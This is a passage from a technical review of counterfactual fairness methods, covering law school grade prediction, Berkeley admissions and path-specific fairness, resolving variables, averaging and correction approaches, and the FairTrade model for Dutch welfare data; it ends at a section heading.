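Kusner and colleagues trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest. They compared Fair K and Fair Add with two unfair baselines: Full, which uses race, sex and both scores, and Unaware, which uses only the scores. They say they used logistic regression, but they presumably mean linear regression, because FYA is continuous and they report errors for a continuous prediction. Silva uses linear regression in later code for the same data.

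Kusner and colleagues report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It was 0.873 for Full, 0.894 for Unaware, 0.918 for Fair Add and 0.929 for Fair K. Fair K makes weaker assumptions than Fair Add and has the larger error. They conclude that fairness reduces accuracy by "a small amount", and the fair models' errors are indeed only 5% and 6% larger than Full's.

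Whether that is small depends on how predictable these grades are. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* that a predictor that gives every student the same number has an error of 0.940, approximately the standard deviation of the grades. The next table measures improvement over this baseline in squared error.

| Model | RMSE | Variance in grades explained | Share of Full's improvement kept |
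|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for everyone | 0.940 | 0% | 0% |
| Fair K | 0.929 | 2.3% | 17% |
| Fair Add | 0.918 | 4.6% | 34% |
| Unaware | 0.894 | 9.5% | 69% |
| Full | 0.873 | 13.7% | 100% |

By this measure, the fair models lose most of their predictive value. These shares are approximate because Tian and colleagues used only white, Black and Asian students, so the spread in the 2017 test set may have been slightly different. If it was 0.93, Fair K kept 2% of the improvement and Fair Add kept 22%. If it was 0.95, Fair K kept 28% and Fair Add kept 43%.

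The loss is easiest to explain for Fair Add. A linear regression on race, sex and the two scores makes the same predictions as one on race, sex and the two residuals, because each set of inputs can be computed from the other. The residuals are uncorrelated with race and sex, so Full's prediction is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, one based on the average grades of the student's race and sex, and the other identical to what Fair Add uses. Fair Add's mean squared error is 0.843 and Full's is 0.762. The difference of 0.081 is approximately the variance in grades that race and sex account for, and is about two-thirds of Full's improvement over a constant prediction.

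So most of Full's success came from differences in average grades between groups. If Level 3 is right, those differences are effects of race and sex, and no counterfactually fair predictor can reproduce them. The resulting loss of accuracy is the same kind as the η²Var(A) in the university example. Fair K's squared error is higher by another 0.020, probably because it compresses two scores into one variable and discards what is specific to each.

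### Testing fairness on simulated students

Nobody can observe what a student's grades would have been with a different race, so Kusner and colleagues simulated them. They assumed the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data, and generated each student's scores twice, once with the student's actual race and sex and once with one of these changed. They then plotted the distributions of predictions from the Full and Unaware models for the original and altered data. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, its two curves should coincide.

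The poster compares women with men, and Black, Asian and Mexican students each with white students. The Full model's curves separated for every change of race but nearly coincided for sex. The Unaware model showed a similar pattern with smaller gaps.

The baselines appear fair by sex because sex has little effect on scores in the fitted model. The estimated weights for men and women were 0.93 and 1.06 in the GPA equation and 1.1 for both in the LSAT equation. Changing a student's sex therefore hardly changed the simulated scores, so it could hardly change predictions based on them. Kusner and colleagues give the same explanation. Nothing in the baselines' design ensures this result, so the same procedures could produce unfair predictors in a dataset where sex had a larger effect on scores.

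The plots also reveal unfairness more reliably than they establish fairness, because they compare whole populations and can hide changes to individual students' predictions that cancel out. Kusner and colleagues also describe fitting the baselines to both the original and the counterfactual data, but the definition of counterfactual fairness concerns a single predictor, and refitting it can change the gap.

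In the supplement, Kusner and colleagues anticipate the criticism that their method "obviously" does better on data that fit its assumptions. They respond that researchers usually assess causal methods this way, by simulating data from a model that the algorithm covers. In their view, the main question for a new concept is how competing methods behave with limited data when the assumptions hold. They leave robustness to later work on approximate fairness.

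That is a reasonable defense of simulation, but it doesn't fit this test very well. The plots cover only Full and Unaware, so they don't show how close Fair K or Fair Add comes to fairness with limited data. They do show that Full and Unaware, the usual alternatives, would be unfair in a world like the Level 2 model, a useful but more modest result.

Tian and colleagues later tested Fair K on counterfactuals from a different model. They trained a neural network to compress each student's scores and grade into a code, with a penalty for any difference between the codes' distributions across races. The network could then reconstruct a student's record with another race. They measured the distance between the distributions of predictions for different races, with zero meaning no difference. The average distance was 82.7 for Full, 12.4 for Unaware and 4.0 for Fair K. Fair K no longer reaches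 zero, but it is still much closer to fairness than the baselines when the counterfactuals don't come from its own equations. The test compares whole distributions rather than individual predictions, and it depends on the neural network's counterfactuals being realistic.

### Whether the averaged prediction is fair

The lemma guarantees fairness for a predictor that uses U. But a school never sees U, so FairLearning averages its predictions over the values of U that fit the applicant's record. If the applicant's race had been different, the record would have been different too, and the school would have averaged over a different distribution of U. The resulting prediction might therefore have been different.

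With additive errors, the residuals are the same in both worlds, and at Level 3 the record determines them exactly, so a prediction based on them would not change. The prediction would also stay the same if a linear model recovers U only partly, as with the noisy color score in the red car example, provided that each person's noise is the same in both worlds.

In general, the reported number can change, because the protected attribute can affect how much the school can find out about K even when it doesn't affect K itself. Suppose half of all students have K = 1, the rest have K = 0, and the predictor is K. Students with A = 0 take a test and pass it exactly when K = 1. Students with A = 1 are not allowed to take the test. A student with A = 0 who passes gets a prediction of 1. If the same student had A = 1, there would be no pass on record, and the school could only average over both values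 of K, giving a prediction of ½.

Fair K has a milder version of this problem. In the Level 2 model, race affects the expected LSAT score, and a Poisson variable with a higher expected value carries more information about K. Estimates of K therefore stay closer to the average for groups with lower expected scores, so a strong student in such a group gets less credit than they would in another group. The effect is probably small here, because the groups' expected scores do not differ drastically, but the lemma does not rule it out.

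### Later results on the same data

Later studies have improved on the 2017 errors, although they differ in which students they include and how they infer the latent variable. The table shows RMSE for linear or similarly simple predictors.

| Study | Unrestricted | Without protected attributes | Latent knowledge | Study's other fair method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.918 |
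| Tian and colleagues | 0.883 | 0.917 | 0.904 | 0.902 |
| Kim and Kim | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 | none |
| *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* | 0.861 | not reported | 0.936 | 0.908 |

Kim and Kim's results rank the models in the same order as the 2017 results. Kim and Kim also report much lower errors for models built from many decision trees, including 0.75 for a counterfactually fair one. But they do not mention splitting the data into training and test sets, and such models can fit their training data very closely. An error of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that flexible models can predict new students' grades this well.

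Tian and colleagues found that the latent-knowledge predictor was more accurate than the one that omits race, the reverse of the 2017 result. Their narrower sample seems unlikely to explain this alone. Their own method, EXOC, adds a second latent variable that acts as a cause of race and carries information relevant to grades. Its error of 0.902 is 0.002 below that of the latent-knowledge predictor, a difference smaller than the reported variation between runs of about 0.005. Using this variable also raises a question of principle, because Kusner and colleagues would normally advise adding a cause of race, such as the mother's race, to the protected set.

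The method in the 2026 paper on optimal transport reduces error more. It starts with the predictions of an unrestricted model and groups students with similar inferred ability. Within each ability group, it ranks students against others of their own race, then gives each student the average of the predictions at that rank across races. Suppose two students of equal ability are each at the 75th percentile for their race, where the original predictions are 0.4 and 0. If the two races have the same number of students, both students get 0.2. Students with the same inferred ability but different ranks still get different predictions, so the method keeps information that Fair K discards. Among Black and white students, the method reduced the error from 0.936 to 0.908.

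That improvement has two caveats. First, the paper infers each student's ability partly from the first-year grade itself, which a school cannot do for an applicant, so all the prediction errors it reports may be too low. Second, the method meets a looser standard of fairness, which redraws the chance influences on a student's scores in the counterfactual world. By a stricter standard, it was no fairer than the unrestricted model, an ordinary regression. In a separate comparison, the paper computed an exact counterfactual for each student and measured how much the prediction changed, which was 0.148 for its method, 0.136 for the unrestricted model, and zero for both Fair K and the method of Zhou and colleagues, which combines factual and counterfactual predictions.

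The results also depend on the quality of the latent variable. When the same paper inferred ability with a standard neural network instead of the 2017 equations, the variable contained information about race. The gap between races in Fair K's predictions was then 69% as large as in the unrestricted model's. A network with a penalty for such leakage reduced that figure to about 1%. Random errors in the latent variable seem to matter less for accuracy. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that adding noise to the background variables for the law school data only slightly increased the errors of counterfactually fair predictors.

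In all of these studies, even the unrestricted linear models have errors between 0.85 and 0.89, compared with 0.94 for predicting a constant. Silva says the dataset has a relatively low signal-to-noise ratio, and gives this as one reason different methods rank the same students so differently. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between fair methods is therefore large relative to the possible improvement over a constant, but small enough that a change in the sample could reverse it.

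## Berkeley admissions: using variables that the protected attribute affects fairly

In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied for graduate study. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found in 1975 that each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, although the overall gap looked like discrimination. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants.

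An invented university with two departments shows how this can happen. Department E admits 60% of its applicants and department H admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of the men and 37.5% of the women apply to E, and everyone else applies to H, the university admits 44% of the men and 35% of the women.

In the law school example, Kusner and colleagues treated every effect of race and sex on a student's record as something to remove. At Berkeley, sex affected which department people applied to, and the department affected their chance of admission. The question is whether a predictor of admission may use the department anyway.

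### Declaring a path fair

Under the original definition, the lemma does not cover a predictor that uses department, because department is a descendant of sex. The predictor could safely use only the background causes of department choice, meaning the factors other than sex that inclined a person toward a department.

In the supplement to their 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues argue that this can be too strict. They first suppose that sex affects admission only through department. They judge the higher rejection rate among women acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of department, and say one could then stop treating sex as a protected attribute. They next add a direct arrow from sex to admission, which represents discrimination between people who applied to the same department. Sex now needs protection, but they still see no need to remove its influence from department.

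Department is then a fair descendant. To allow for such variables, the designer lists the unfair paths from A to the outcome. Let s stand for a person's recorded values of the features that lie on none of those paths. The predictor is fair if, for every record r,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a,\,s} = y \mid r) = P(\hat{Y}_{a',\,s} = y \mid r)$$

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute. The subscripts mean that an intervention sets A and holds the features in s at their recorded values. For a woman who applied to Berkeley, the definition compares her actual prediction with the one she would have received as a man who applied to the same department. A predictor based on department alone passes. If every feature lies on an unfair path, the intervention holds nothing fixed, and this becomes the original definition. Kusner and colleagues call the new version path-dependent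 counterfactual fairness, and later papers mostly say path-specific.

US employment law contains a similar idea. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, cite a 1996 ruling in which an appeals court asked what the employer would have done if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age "and everything else had been the same." They interpret "everything else" as the applicant's qualifications, held at the values they had under the person's actual sex.

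### When one variable carries both kinds of influence

A protected attribute can affect the same variable both fairly and unfairly. Loftus and colleagues extend the Berkeley example with a source of funding, X₁, that depends on both the applicant's sex, A, and the department, X₂. They allow every influence of sex that passes through department, including its effect on funding, but forbid the direct influence of sex on funding and any direct use of sex by the predictor.

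To express this, they give A different values along different arrows:

$$\hat{Y}\big(a',\; X_1(a', X_2(a)),\; X_2(a)\big)$$

This nested counterfactual is easiest to read from the inside out. X₂(a) is the department the person chose, given their actual sex. X₁(a′, X₂(a)) is the funding they would have received in that department if their sex had been different. The predictor is fair if, given the person's record, this expression has the same distribution when a replaces a′ throughout.

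In this graph, the nested version agrees with the 2017 definition because X₂(a) is the department on record. The two can disagree in other graphs. Suppose an offer of funding influenced which department people chose, instead of the other way around. Department would then lie on both an unfair path through funding and a fair path directly from sex. The 2017 definition would no longer hold department fixed, so it would treat the whole effect of sex on department as unfair. A nested counterfactual can still separate the two influences by using the person's actual sex along one arrow and the alternative along the other.

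The next step is to find inputs that satisfy the requirement. Loftus and colleagues give the predictor X₂, the background cause U of X₁, and the value that X₁ would take under every possible value of A. For a numerical example, let

$$X_1 = X_2 + 2A + U.$$

A is 1 for men and 0 for women. X₂ is a score that is higher for less crowded departments, and X₁ is the amount of funding. Funding is higher in less crowded departments, and men get 2 units more than women in the same department. For example, a man might have X₂ = 3 and X₁ = 6.

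1. Abduction gives U = 6 − 3 − 2 = 1.
2. In the same department, his funding would be 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 with A = 0, and it is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 with A = 1.
3. The predictor's inputs are therefore 4, 6, 3 and 1.

If A changed to 0 along the forbidden route only, his record would show A = 0, X₂ = 3 and X₁ = 4. Abduction would again give U = 4 − 3 − 0 = 1, and his funding under the two values of A would again be 4 and 6. The four inputs are the same, so any predictor that uses only them gives the same result. If a predictor used recorded funding directly, that input would fall from 6 to 4.

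Loftus and colleagues point out that the predictor can use the man's recorded funding, 6, without breaking the rule. The predictor has one input for funding under A = 0 and another for funding under A = 1, and it uses each the same way regardless of which is the person's actual funding.

The inputs do change if sex also affects department. Suppose X₂ = A + V, where V is a second background variable, so this man has V = 2. If he had been a woman in every respect, X₂ would have been 2 and X₁ would have been 3, and the inputs would have been 3, 5, 2 and 1. His prediction could differ, which the path-specific version allows and the original does not. Under the original definition, the predictor could use only the information in V = 2 and U = 1.

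The two funding figures add no information, because anyone who knows X₂, U and the funding equation can calculate them. They may still help a simple second-stage model that could not easily learn the equation.

### When department stands in for sex

Choosing the permitted inputs does not determine how much weight the predictor gives them. In a modified version of the two-department example, both departments discriminate. E admits 60% of men and 50% of women, while H admits 20% of men and 10% of women. Equal numbers of men and women apply, in the same pattern as before.

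A predictor that uses only department learns an admission rate of 56.2% for E and 13.9% for H, a gap of 42.3 percentage points. But applying to E instead of H raises the chance of admission by exactly 40 points for both men and women. The extra 2.3 points arise because most applicants to E are men and most applicants to H are women. The predictor satisfies path-specific fairness, since changing only a person's sex would not change their prediction. Yet it gives everyone who applies to H, including men, a lower prediction partly because of discrimination against women.

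The designer can avoid this by including sex when fitting the model, then averaging the predictions for men and women in each department. That gives 55% for E and 15% for H, which restores the 40-point gap. This is the same calculation as the "discrimination-free" insurance price, which equalized prices for people with the same car. It makes more sense here, if department is a legitimate basis for the prediction.

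### Resolving variables

Other methods for keeping fair influences differ in how much information they discard. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) labels variables instead of paths. A resolving variable, such as department, is one that A influences in a way the designer accepts as nondiscriminatory. A predictor shows "unresolved discrimination" if some path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

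The simplest way to avoid this is to use only features that are free of unresolved discrimination. In the funding example, the designer would keep X₂ and drop X₁, because an arrow runs directly from sex to funding. Dropping X₁ also removes the fair effect of department on funding and everything U reveals about the person.

The algebra shows why. If the predictor is λ₂X₂ + λ₁X₁, substituting the funding equation gives

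$$(\lambda_2 + \lambda_1)X_2 + 2\lambda_1 A + \lambda_1 U.$$

Without A as an input, the term 2λ₁A disappears only if λ₁ = 0, which means ignoring funding. If the predictor can use A, the designer can give A a weight of −2λ₁ to cancel the unfair term. The predictor then uses X₁ − 2A, which is 4 for the man in the example. As with the red car, the predictor needs access to the protected attribute to remove its influence.

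Kilbertus and colleagues call this approach skeptical because it treats every path from A as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. They also describe a "benevolent" approach, which allows every path unless it passes through a variable the designer has marked as a proxy, such as a person's name. The choice between them matters for paths that nobody has a firm view about, which only the benevolent approach permits.

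They also prove that, in general, one cannot detect unresolved discrimination from data alone. They construct two causal graphs that produce the same data and the same best unrestricted predictor. That predictor depends on A only through a resolving variable in one graph, but uses A directly in the other. No statistic calculated from the predictions, features, protected attribute and outcomes can distinguish the two graphs, so the designer has to defend a graph on other grounds.

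Loftus and colleagues object that the procedures of Kilbertus and colleagues constrain only group-level effects, which can hide opposite effects on individuals.

### Averaging over unfair descendants

Nabi and Shpitser measure discrimination as the average effect of A on the outcome along the unfair paths. They fit a model to the data while constraining this effect to be close to zero. The fitted model describes a hypothetical "fair world" as similar to the real one as the constraint allows.

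But a new applicant comes from the real world, and some of their features reflect its unfairness. Nabi and Shpitser see no unique way to determine what those features would have been in the fair world, so they average over all the possible values. In the funding example, this would replace the man's 6 with an average, and the prediction would no longer reflect his own U.

The averaging can also remove fair features, depending on how the designer estimates the effect. Nabi and Shpitser imagine a construction agency that hires partly based on a strength test. They accept the test as relevant to the job but object to any influence from an applicant's number of children. With their simplest estimator, the final prediction averages over both the test result and the number of children, so the applicant's own test result doesn't affect it.

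They tried the method on the Adult dataset, which has records for 48,842 people and is commonly used to test predictions of whether someone earns more than $50,000. They treated the direct effect of sex on income, and any effect through marital status, as unfair. In an unrestricted model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times as high if her sex and marital status had been what they would be for a man. The constrained model kept this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, but accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Dropping sex from the inputs preserved accuracy but did not remove the discrimination.

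Accuracy fell much less in a test on criminal defendants, from 67.8% to 66.4%. This test counted only the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending as unfair and allowed the effect through prior convictions.

Nabi and Shpitser argue that discarding some information is unavoidable, because using all of it as effectively as possible makes the prediction discriminatory. Loftus and colleagues list this loss of information as a serious disadvantage. They add that the fitting can be difficult, and that the unfair effect often cannot be calculated from data, for example when a fair and an unfair path share their first step. In such cases, Nabi and Shpitser would rather have no method for now than alter the causal model until the effect can be calculated.

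In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) developed a version without what they call "inefficient averaging." It treats the outcomes of new applicants as missing data and fits one constrained model to past and new applicants together. The designer has to refit the model whenever another applicant arrives.

### Correcting unfair descendants

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) keeps the features on unfair paths but corrects them for each person. The method first fits a model of how the data arose, with no fairness constraint. It then infers each person's background variables and recalculates the affected features with A set to a baseline value along the unfair arrows only. If women are the baseline in the funding example, the man's corrected funding is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, and his department value stays at 3.

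Chiappa compares this correction with averaging in a linear model. Under simplifying assumptions, both methods subtract the same unfair effect from a prediction. The correction starts from a prediction based on the person's full record, so it keeps what is particular to that person. Averaging does not, because it starts from a prediction based only on A and features such as age.

The next table shows what each method could use for the man with A = 1, X₂ = 3 and X₁ = 6.

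| Method | Information used | Fair information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving variables, without A as an input | 3 | Everything funding reveals |
| Resolving variables, with A as an input | 3 and 4 | None |
| Averaging | At most 3, and an average in place of 6 | His own U |
| Correction | 3 and 4 | None |
| Funding under every value of A | 4, 6, 3 and 1 | None |

The methods that keep all the information about individuals need an equation for funding, which data cannot fully confirm. Nabi and Shpitser avoid specifying one by averaging, although they still need assumptions about how counterfactuals relate to one another. Averaging gives up information about individuals in exchange for weaker assumptions, which is hard to justify if the designer already trusts the equation.

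### Chiappa's experiments

In an earlier version of *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) tested the correction on records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants, which contain only sex, department and the admission decision. In these records, Berkeley admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women, and department accounted for the whole gap. They altered the data to add direct discrimination against women, then tried to remove it.

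A predictor that used both sex and department was right 71.6% of the time, while one that used only the effect of department was right 67.9% of the time. The lower figure was the target, because the extra accuracy came from reproducing discrimination that the researchers had added to the data. The paper's method reached 67.1% on 1,026 test cases, a shortfall equivalent to about eight applicants, which could easily be chance.

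This test was favorable because department needed no correction and Chiappa and Gillam had added the discrimination themselves, so they knew what to remove. They still encoded department as a latent variable and reconstructed it, to see how much information the process would lose. It seems to lose very little for a single feature.

The Adult data are harder because sex affects marital status, which affects education and work. Chiappa used the same causal graph as Nabi and Shpitser and inferred the background variables with a neural network. If the network's equations are wrong, those variables can still contain information about sex, so during training Chiappa penalized any difference between their distributions for men and women.

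| Predictor on the Adult data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 82.7% |
| Correction, no penalty | 81.2% |
| Correction, medium penalty | about 78% |
| Correction, highest penalty | 73.4% |
| Averaging, constraint too loose to have any effect | 73.8% |
| Averaging, unfair effect nearly eliminated | 73.4% |

The two averaging results are the most informative. In the first, Chiappa set the limit on the unfair effect above its unrestricted value, so the constraint changed nothing, yet accuracy still fell by 8.9 points. In the second, removing nearly all of the unfair effect lowered accuracy by only another 0.4 points. Almost all of the loss came from averaging, which undermines the view that fairness made it unavoidable.

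The results for correction are less clear. Chiappa treats 78% as the accuracy of a fair predictor because, at that penalty, the background variables looked similar for men and women when plotted. This judgment by eye does not measure how much any individual's prediction would change. Chiappa and Gillam had also described 74% as the accuracy of a dummy classifier. Compared with that baseline, averaging lost all the predictive value, and correction kept a little under half.

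Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is needed. Kusner and colleagues argued that making the background variables look alike across groups is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness, and that a well-justified causal model needs no such adjustment. Chiappa and Gillam answered with a simulation in which the true equation had a nonlinear term that their model lacked. The missing term ended up in the estimated background variable, which then differed between the groups. Both points can be right, since the penalty is unnecessary if the model's equations are correct but can reduce the damage if they are not. The penalty also seems to destroy legitimate information, and Chiappa and Gillam could not tell whether any such penalty would do this or only the one they used.

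Chiappa's last test used 1,000 loan applicants from the German Credit dataset. It treated any direct effect of sex on credit risk as unfair, along with any effect through savings, checking account or housing. Accuracy was 76.0% with and without the correction, at every penalty. The inferred variables hardly differed between men and women, so there was probably little unfair influence to remove. With only 300 people in the test set, a small loss of accuracy would also have been hard to detect.

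### Who decides which paths are fair

All of these methods depend on a judgment that data cannot supply. Kusner and colleagues based theirs on free will, which in their view overrides any cultural conditions behind women's choice of department. A year later, the same four researchers, writing as Loftus and colleagues, were more cautious. They quote Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell's conclusion that women are "shunted by their socialisation and education" into more crowded and less well funded fields, which often lead to poorer job prospects. Applicants had some say in where they applied, but they did not choose the gender norms they grew up with or the shortage of role models. Loftus and colleagues conclude that the outcome can be unfair even if the admissions decisions were not biased. They call the free-will assumption a judgment call, though one that many analysts would accept.

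Chiappa allows the path for a narrower reason, that the effect of department choice is not unfair "as far as the college is concerned," which avoids the question of free will. An admissions committee can treat applicants to the same department equally, but it cannot undo their upbringing. The argument works well for judging the committee, but less well for judging the university, which controls how many places and how much money each department gets.

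Whether a path is fair can therefore depend on what the prediction is for. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a physical fitness test, which may be a fair basis for hiring construction workers but not accountants, even though sex affects the results in the same way. They judge such cases by human intuition. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser would consult policymakers, legal experts or the public, while *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* leaves the decision to modelers and stakeholders. None of these proposals covers what to do when the people consulted disagree, as they probably would about Berkeley.

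The law does not settle the matter either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) write in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that Pearl seems to regard the direct effect of sex as what US employment law prohibits. They call this view incomplete at best, because the statute also covers cases where sex was one motivating factor among others.

### Whether department choice is an effect of sex

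Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main objection is more fundamental, because it applies to the arrow from sex to department itself. Separating direct from indirect effects requires modularity, the assumption that each arrow represents a distinct mechanism that could change without altering the others. In the Berkeley graph, we have to imagine changing an applicant's sex where it directly affects admission but not where it affects department.

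They argue that this treats sex as a bodily trait, like shoe size, that exists on its own and then has social consequences. In their view, many of those supposed consequences are part of what sex is as a social status. Being steered toward crowded and poorly funded fields would then be part of what it meant to be a woman in that society, rather than a separate effect of being one. They add that these social meanings make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, different from arbitrary meanness about a physical feature.

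If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, a comparison that changes someone's sex but keeps everything socially attached to it would not describe a change of sex in the relevant sense. This problem would add to the risk that designers label the wrong paths as fair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what makes up a social group, and would settle that question before debating which treatment of the group is fair.

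Three years earlier, Kusner and colleagues had defended the use of race and sex as causes against a different objection, that nobody can manipulate them. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower changes. They also argue that denying these causes would be counterproductive, because a plausible causal chain from race or sex to an outcome is what allows anyone to claim the unfairness is real. Their argument is a good reason to keep causal language, since Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell's remark about socialization is itself a claim about causes. But it does not show that the links in the chain are separate enough for a designer to change one and hold the rest fixed.

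Narrower changes give a partial answer. An experimenter can change only the sex stated on an application form, as researchers do when they swap names on résumés. This change is modular and gives the direct effect a clear meaning. But the sex stated on the form did not influence where the person applied. If A means only the stated sex, department is no longer a descendant of A, and a predictor may use it without anyone having to judge the path fair. The model then cannot represent the steering that Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell described. To represent it, A has to mean sex in the broad social sense, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies to that meaning.

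## Dutch welfare checks: one auxiliary model under five fairness constraints

The earlier examples had few enough variables for someone to write the models' equations by hand. A Dutch welfare recipient's profile can have 78 entries, including income, household, education, property and criminal record, and nobody knows what equations connect them. Rik Helwegen developed a method called FairTrade for such data as a master's student at the University of Amsterdam. Van der Sangen reports in *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* that the work was a response to protests over a large Dutch municipality's use of algorithms to look for welfare fraud in neighborhoods with many migrants. Helwegen first tested the method on about 11,000 profiles, with help from the city of Amsterdam and Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office.

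FairTrade keeps the two stages of Kusner, Loftus and colleagues' method but uses neural networks to estimate the causal model. The causal model can already predict the outcome, so the second-stage model is auxiliary and is used only to predict the outcome from permitted information. A designer can train the causal model once and compare several fairness constraints by changing the auxiliary model's inputs. Helwegen and colleagues later applied FairTrade to 94,274 profiles.

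### Drawing the graph

To draw the graph, Helwegen and colleagues consulted social researchers, data specialists and welfare enforcement officers, and sorted the variables into groups.

| Symbol | Contents | Direct causes in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ethnicity, coded as Western or non-Western background | None |
| Z | Unobserved background | None |
| B (base variables) | Partner's gender, recent change in purchasing power | None |
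| X (other covariates) | Age, education, income, household, benefits, property, number of foreign-born parents | A, Z, B |
| R (resolving variables) | Partner with debts, past crimes, repeat offending | A, Z, B, X |
| Y | A municipality's claim to repay unlawful welfare | A, Z, B, X, R |

*Fair algorithms in context* (Helwegen and Braaksma, 2020) gives socioeconomic status as an example of what Z might represent. But the graph has no arrow from ethnicity to Z, so if ethnicity affects socioeconomic status, Z can include only the part of it that ethnicity did not cause. Similarly, "knowledge" in the law school model could not include the effects of unequal schooling.

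Some of the other assignments are debatable. Treating the change in purchasing power as a base variable assumes that ethnicity has no effect on whether someone's income rises or falls. The paper lists partner's gender in both B and X, perhaps by mistake. Helwegen and colleagues first put age in B, but moved it to X because it was correlated with ethnicity in the data. Changing a person's ethnicity would not change their age, so the correlation probably reflects migration history. The graph cannot represent a correlation that A does not cause, and moving age to X meant that the fair predictors could no longer use it.

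The researchers defined ethnicity partly by the number of foreign-born parents, so this variable resembles the mother's race in the earlier discussion of causes of A and belongs with the protected attribute. Putting it in X does no harm to a predictor that excludes X, but it matters for one that includes X and leaves out only A.

### Learning the mechanisms with an autoencoder

In the second step, FairTrade estimates the equations and each person's Z by adapting the causal effect variational autoencoder, which Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*. A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes a person's record and returns a probability distribution over Z, and the decoder takes a value of Z and returns a distribution over records.

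In FairTrade, the decoder is a chain of networks that follows the arrows in the graph. One network produces X from Z, B and A, another produces R from those variables and X, and a third produces Y from all of these. The encoder therefore performs abduction, and the decoder replaces the handwritten structural equations.

Ideally, training would find the networks that make the recorded data most probable. That would require averaging over every possible value of Z for every person, which is impractical. Training instead maximizes a quantity that can never exceed the one it replaces. For one person, with q(z) for the encoder's distribution and p(z) for a standard normal distribution,

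$$\log p(x,r,y\mid a,b)=\log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(x,r,y\mid a,b,z)\,p(z)}{q(z)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,r,y\mid a,b,z)\,p(z)}{q(z)}\right].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is called the variational lower bound, and it splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x,r,y\mid a,b,z)]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z)-\log q(z)].$$

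The reconstruction term is high when the decoder can recover the person's record from Z, B and A. The regularization term falls as the encoder's distribution moves away from the standard normal.

The regularization term also discourages the encoder from storing ethnicity in Z. The decoder already receives A, so a copy of it in Z would worsen the regularization term without improving the reconstruction. This doesn't guarantee that Z excludes ethnicity, so Helwegen and colleagues checked by plotting Z in two dimensions. The two ethnic groups were distinct at the start of training but overlapped later. They decided against a penalty like Chiappa's because it might distort the causal estimates.

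Louizos and colleagues let their encoder use the outcome Y, so they have to predict Y for new people. Like FairLearning, FairTrade avoids this by keeping Y out of the encoder.

Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that little theory explains when such a network finds the true causal model. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation with Deep Latent Variable Models*, tested the 2017 version on simulated data. They proved that a simple linear version with one latent variable estimates the causal effect correctly, given unlimited data and successful training. When the hidden cause was binary but the model assumed a normal distribution, the estimates did not converge to the correct effect as the data increased. In another test, a linear model with one latent variable too many sometimes gave a wrong effect even though its lower bound was indistinguishable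 from that of a correct model, so a good fit is weak evidence that the mechanisms are right. FairTrade also assumes a normal Z, though some of the factors that shape a welfare recipient's life may be categorical.

### Choosing inputs for the auxiliary model

The third step trains an ordinary neural network on the permitted inputs. Helwegen and colleagues first tried this on the records of 767 premature infants with low birth weight, with simulated treatments and outcomes, following a procedure from *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018). The treatment gave the distribution of outcomes two peaks, and the protected attribute, A, shifted them. When the predictor used Z, the treatment and A, its predictions differed between the groups. Without A, the groups' predictions overlapped but still had two peaks. The peaks merged when the treatment was left out.

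So the choice of inputs controlled which effects reached the prediction, at least for whole groups. The predictions had thinner tails than the true outcomes, which suggests that the autoencoder captured unusual infants poorly. The paper compares only distributions. Because the researchers simulated the outcomes, they could also have generated each infant's outcome under the other value of A and tested fairness for individuals.

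For the welfare data, the auxiliary model can use Z and B freely if the graph is right. The resolving variables need more care. Suppose the designer accepts the direct influence of ethnicity on R as fair, but not its influence through X. The auxiliary model then gets a recalculated version of R:

$$R^{*}=R\big(Z,\,B,\,A,\,X(Z,B,a')\big).$$

The decoder first generates the X that a person with this Z and B would have under a baseline ethnicity a′. It then generates R from that X and the person's actual ethnicity. This nested counterfactual, like the one for research funding at Berkeley, removes the effect of A on X.

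But the Berkeley calculation kept each man's own background variable for funding, while FairTrade's decoder has no background variable specific to R. Two people with the same Z, B and ethnicity therefore get the same distribution of R*, even if only one of them has a criminal record. R* can add only ethnicity to the information in Z and B.

The fairness judgment behind R* is also debatable. Treating a direct effect of ethnicity on someone's criminal record as fair means treating any effects of biased policing as fair too. Helwegen and colleagues say they assigned the variables only for research and that nobody uses the model in practice.

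### Paths that cannot be separated

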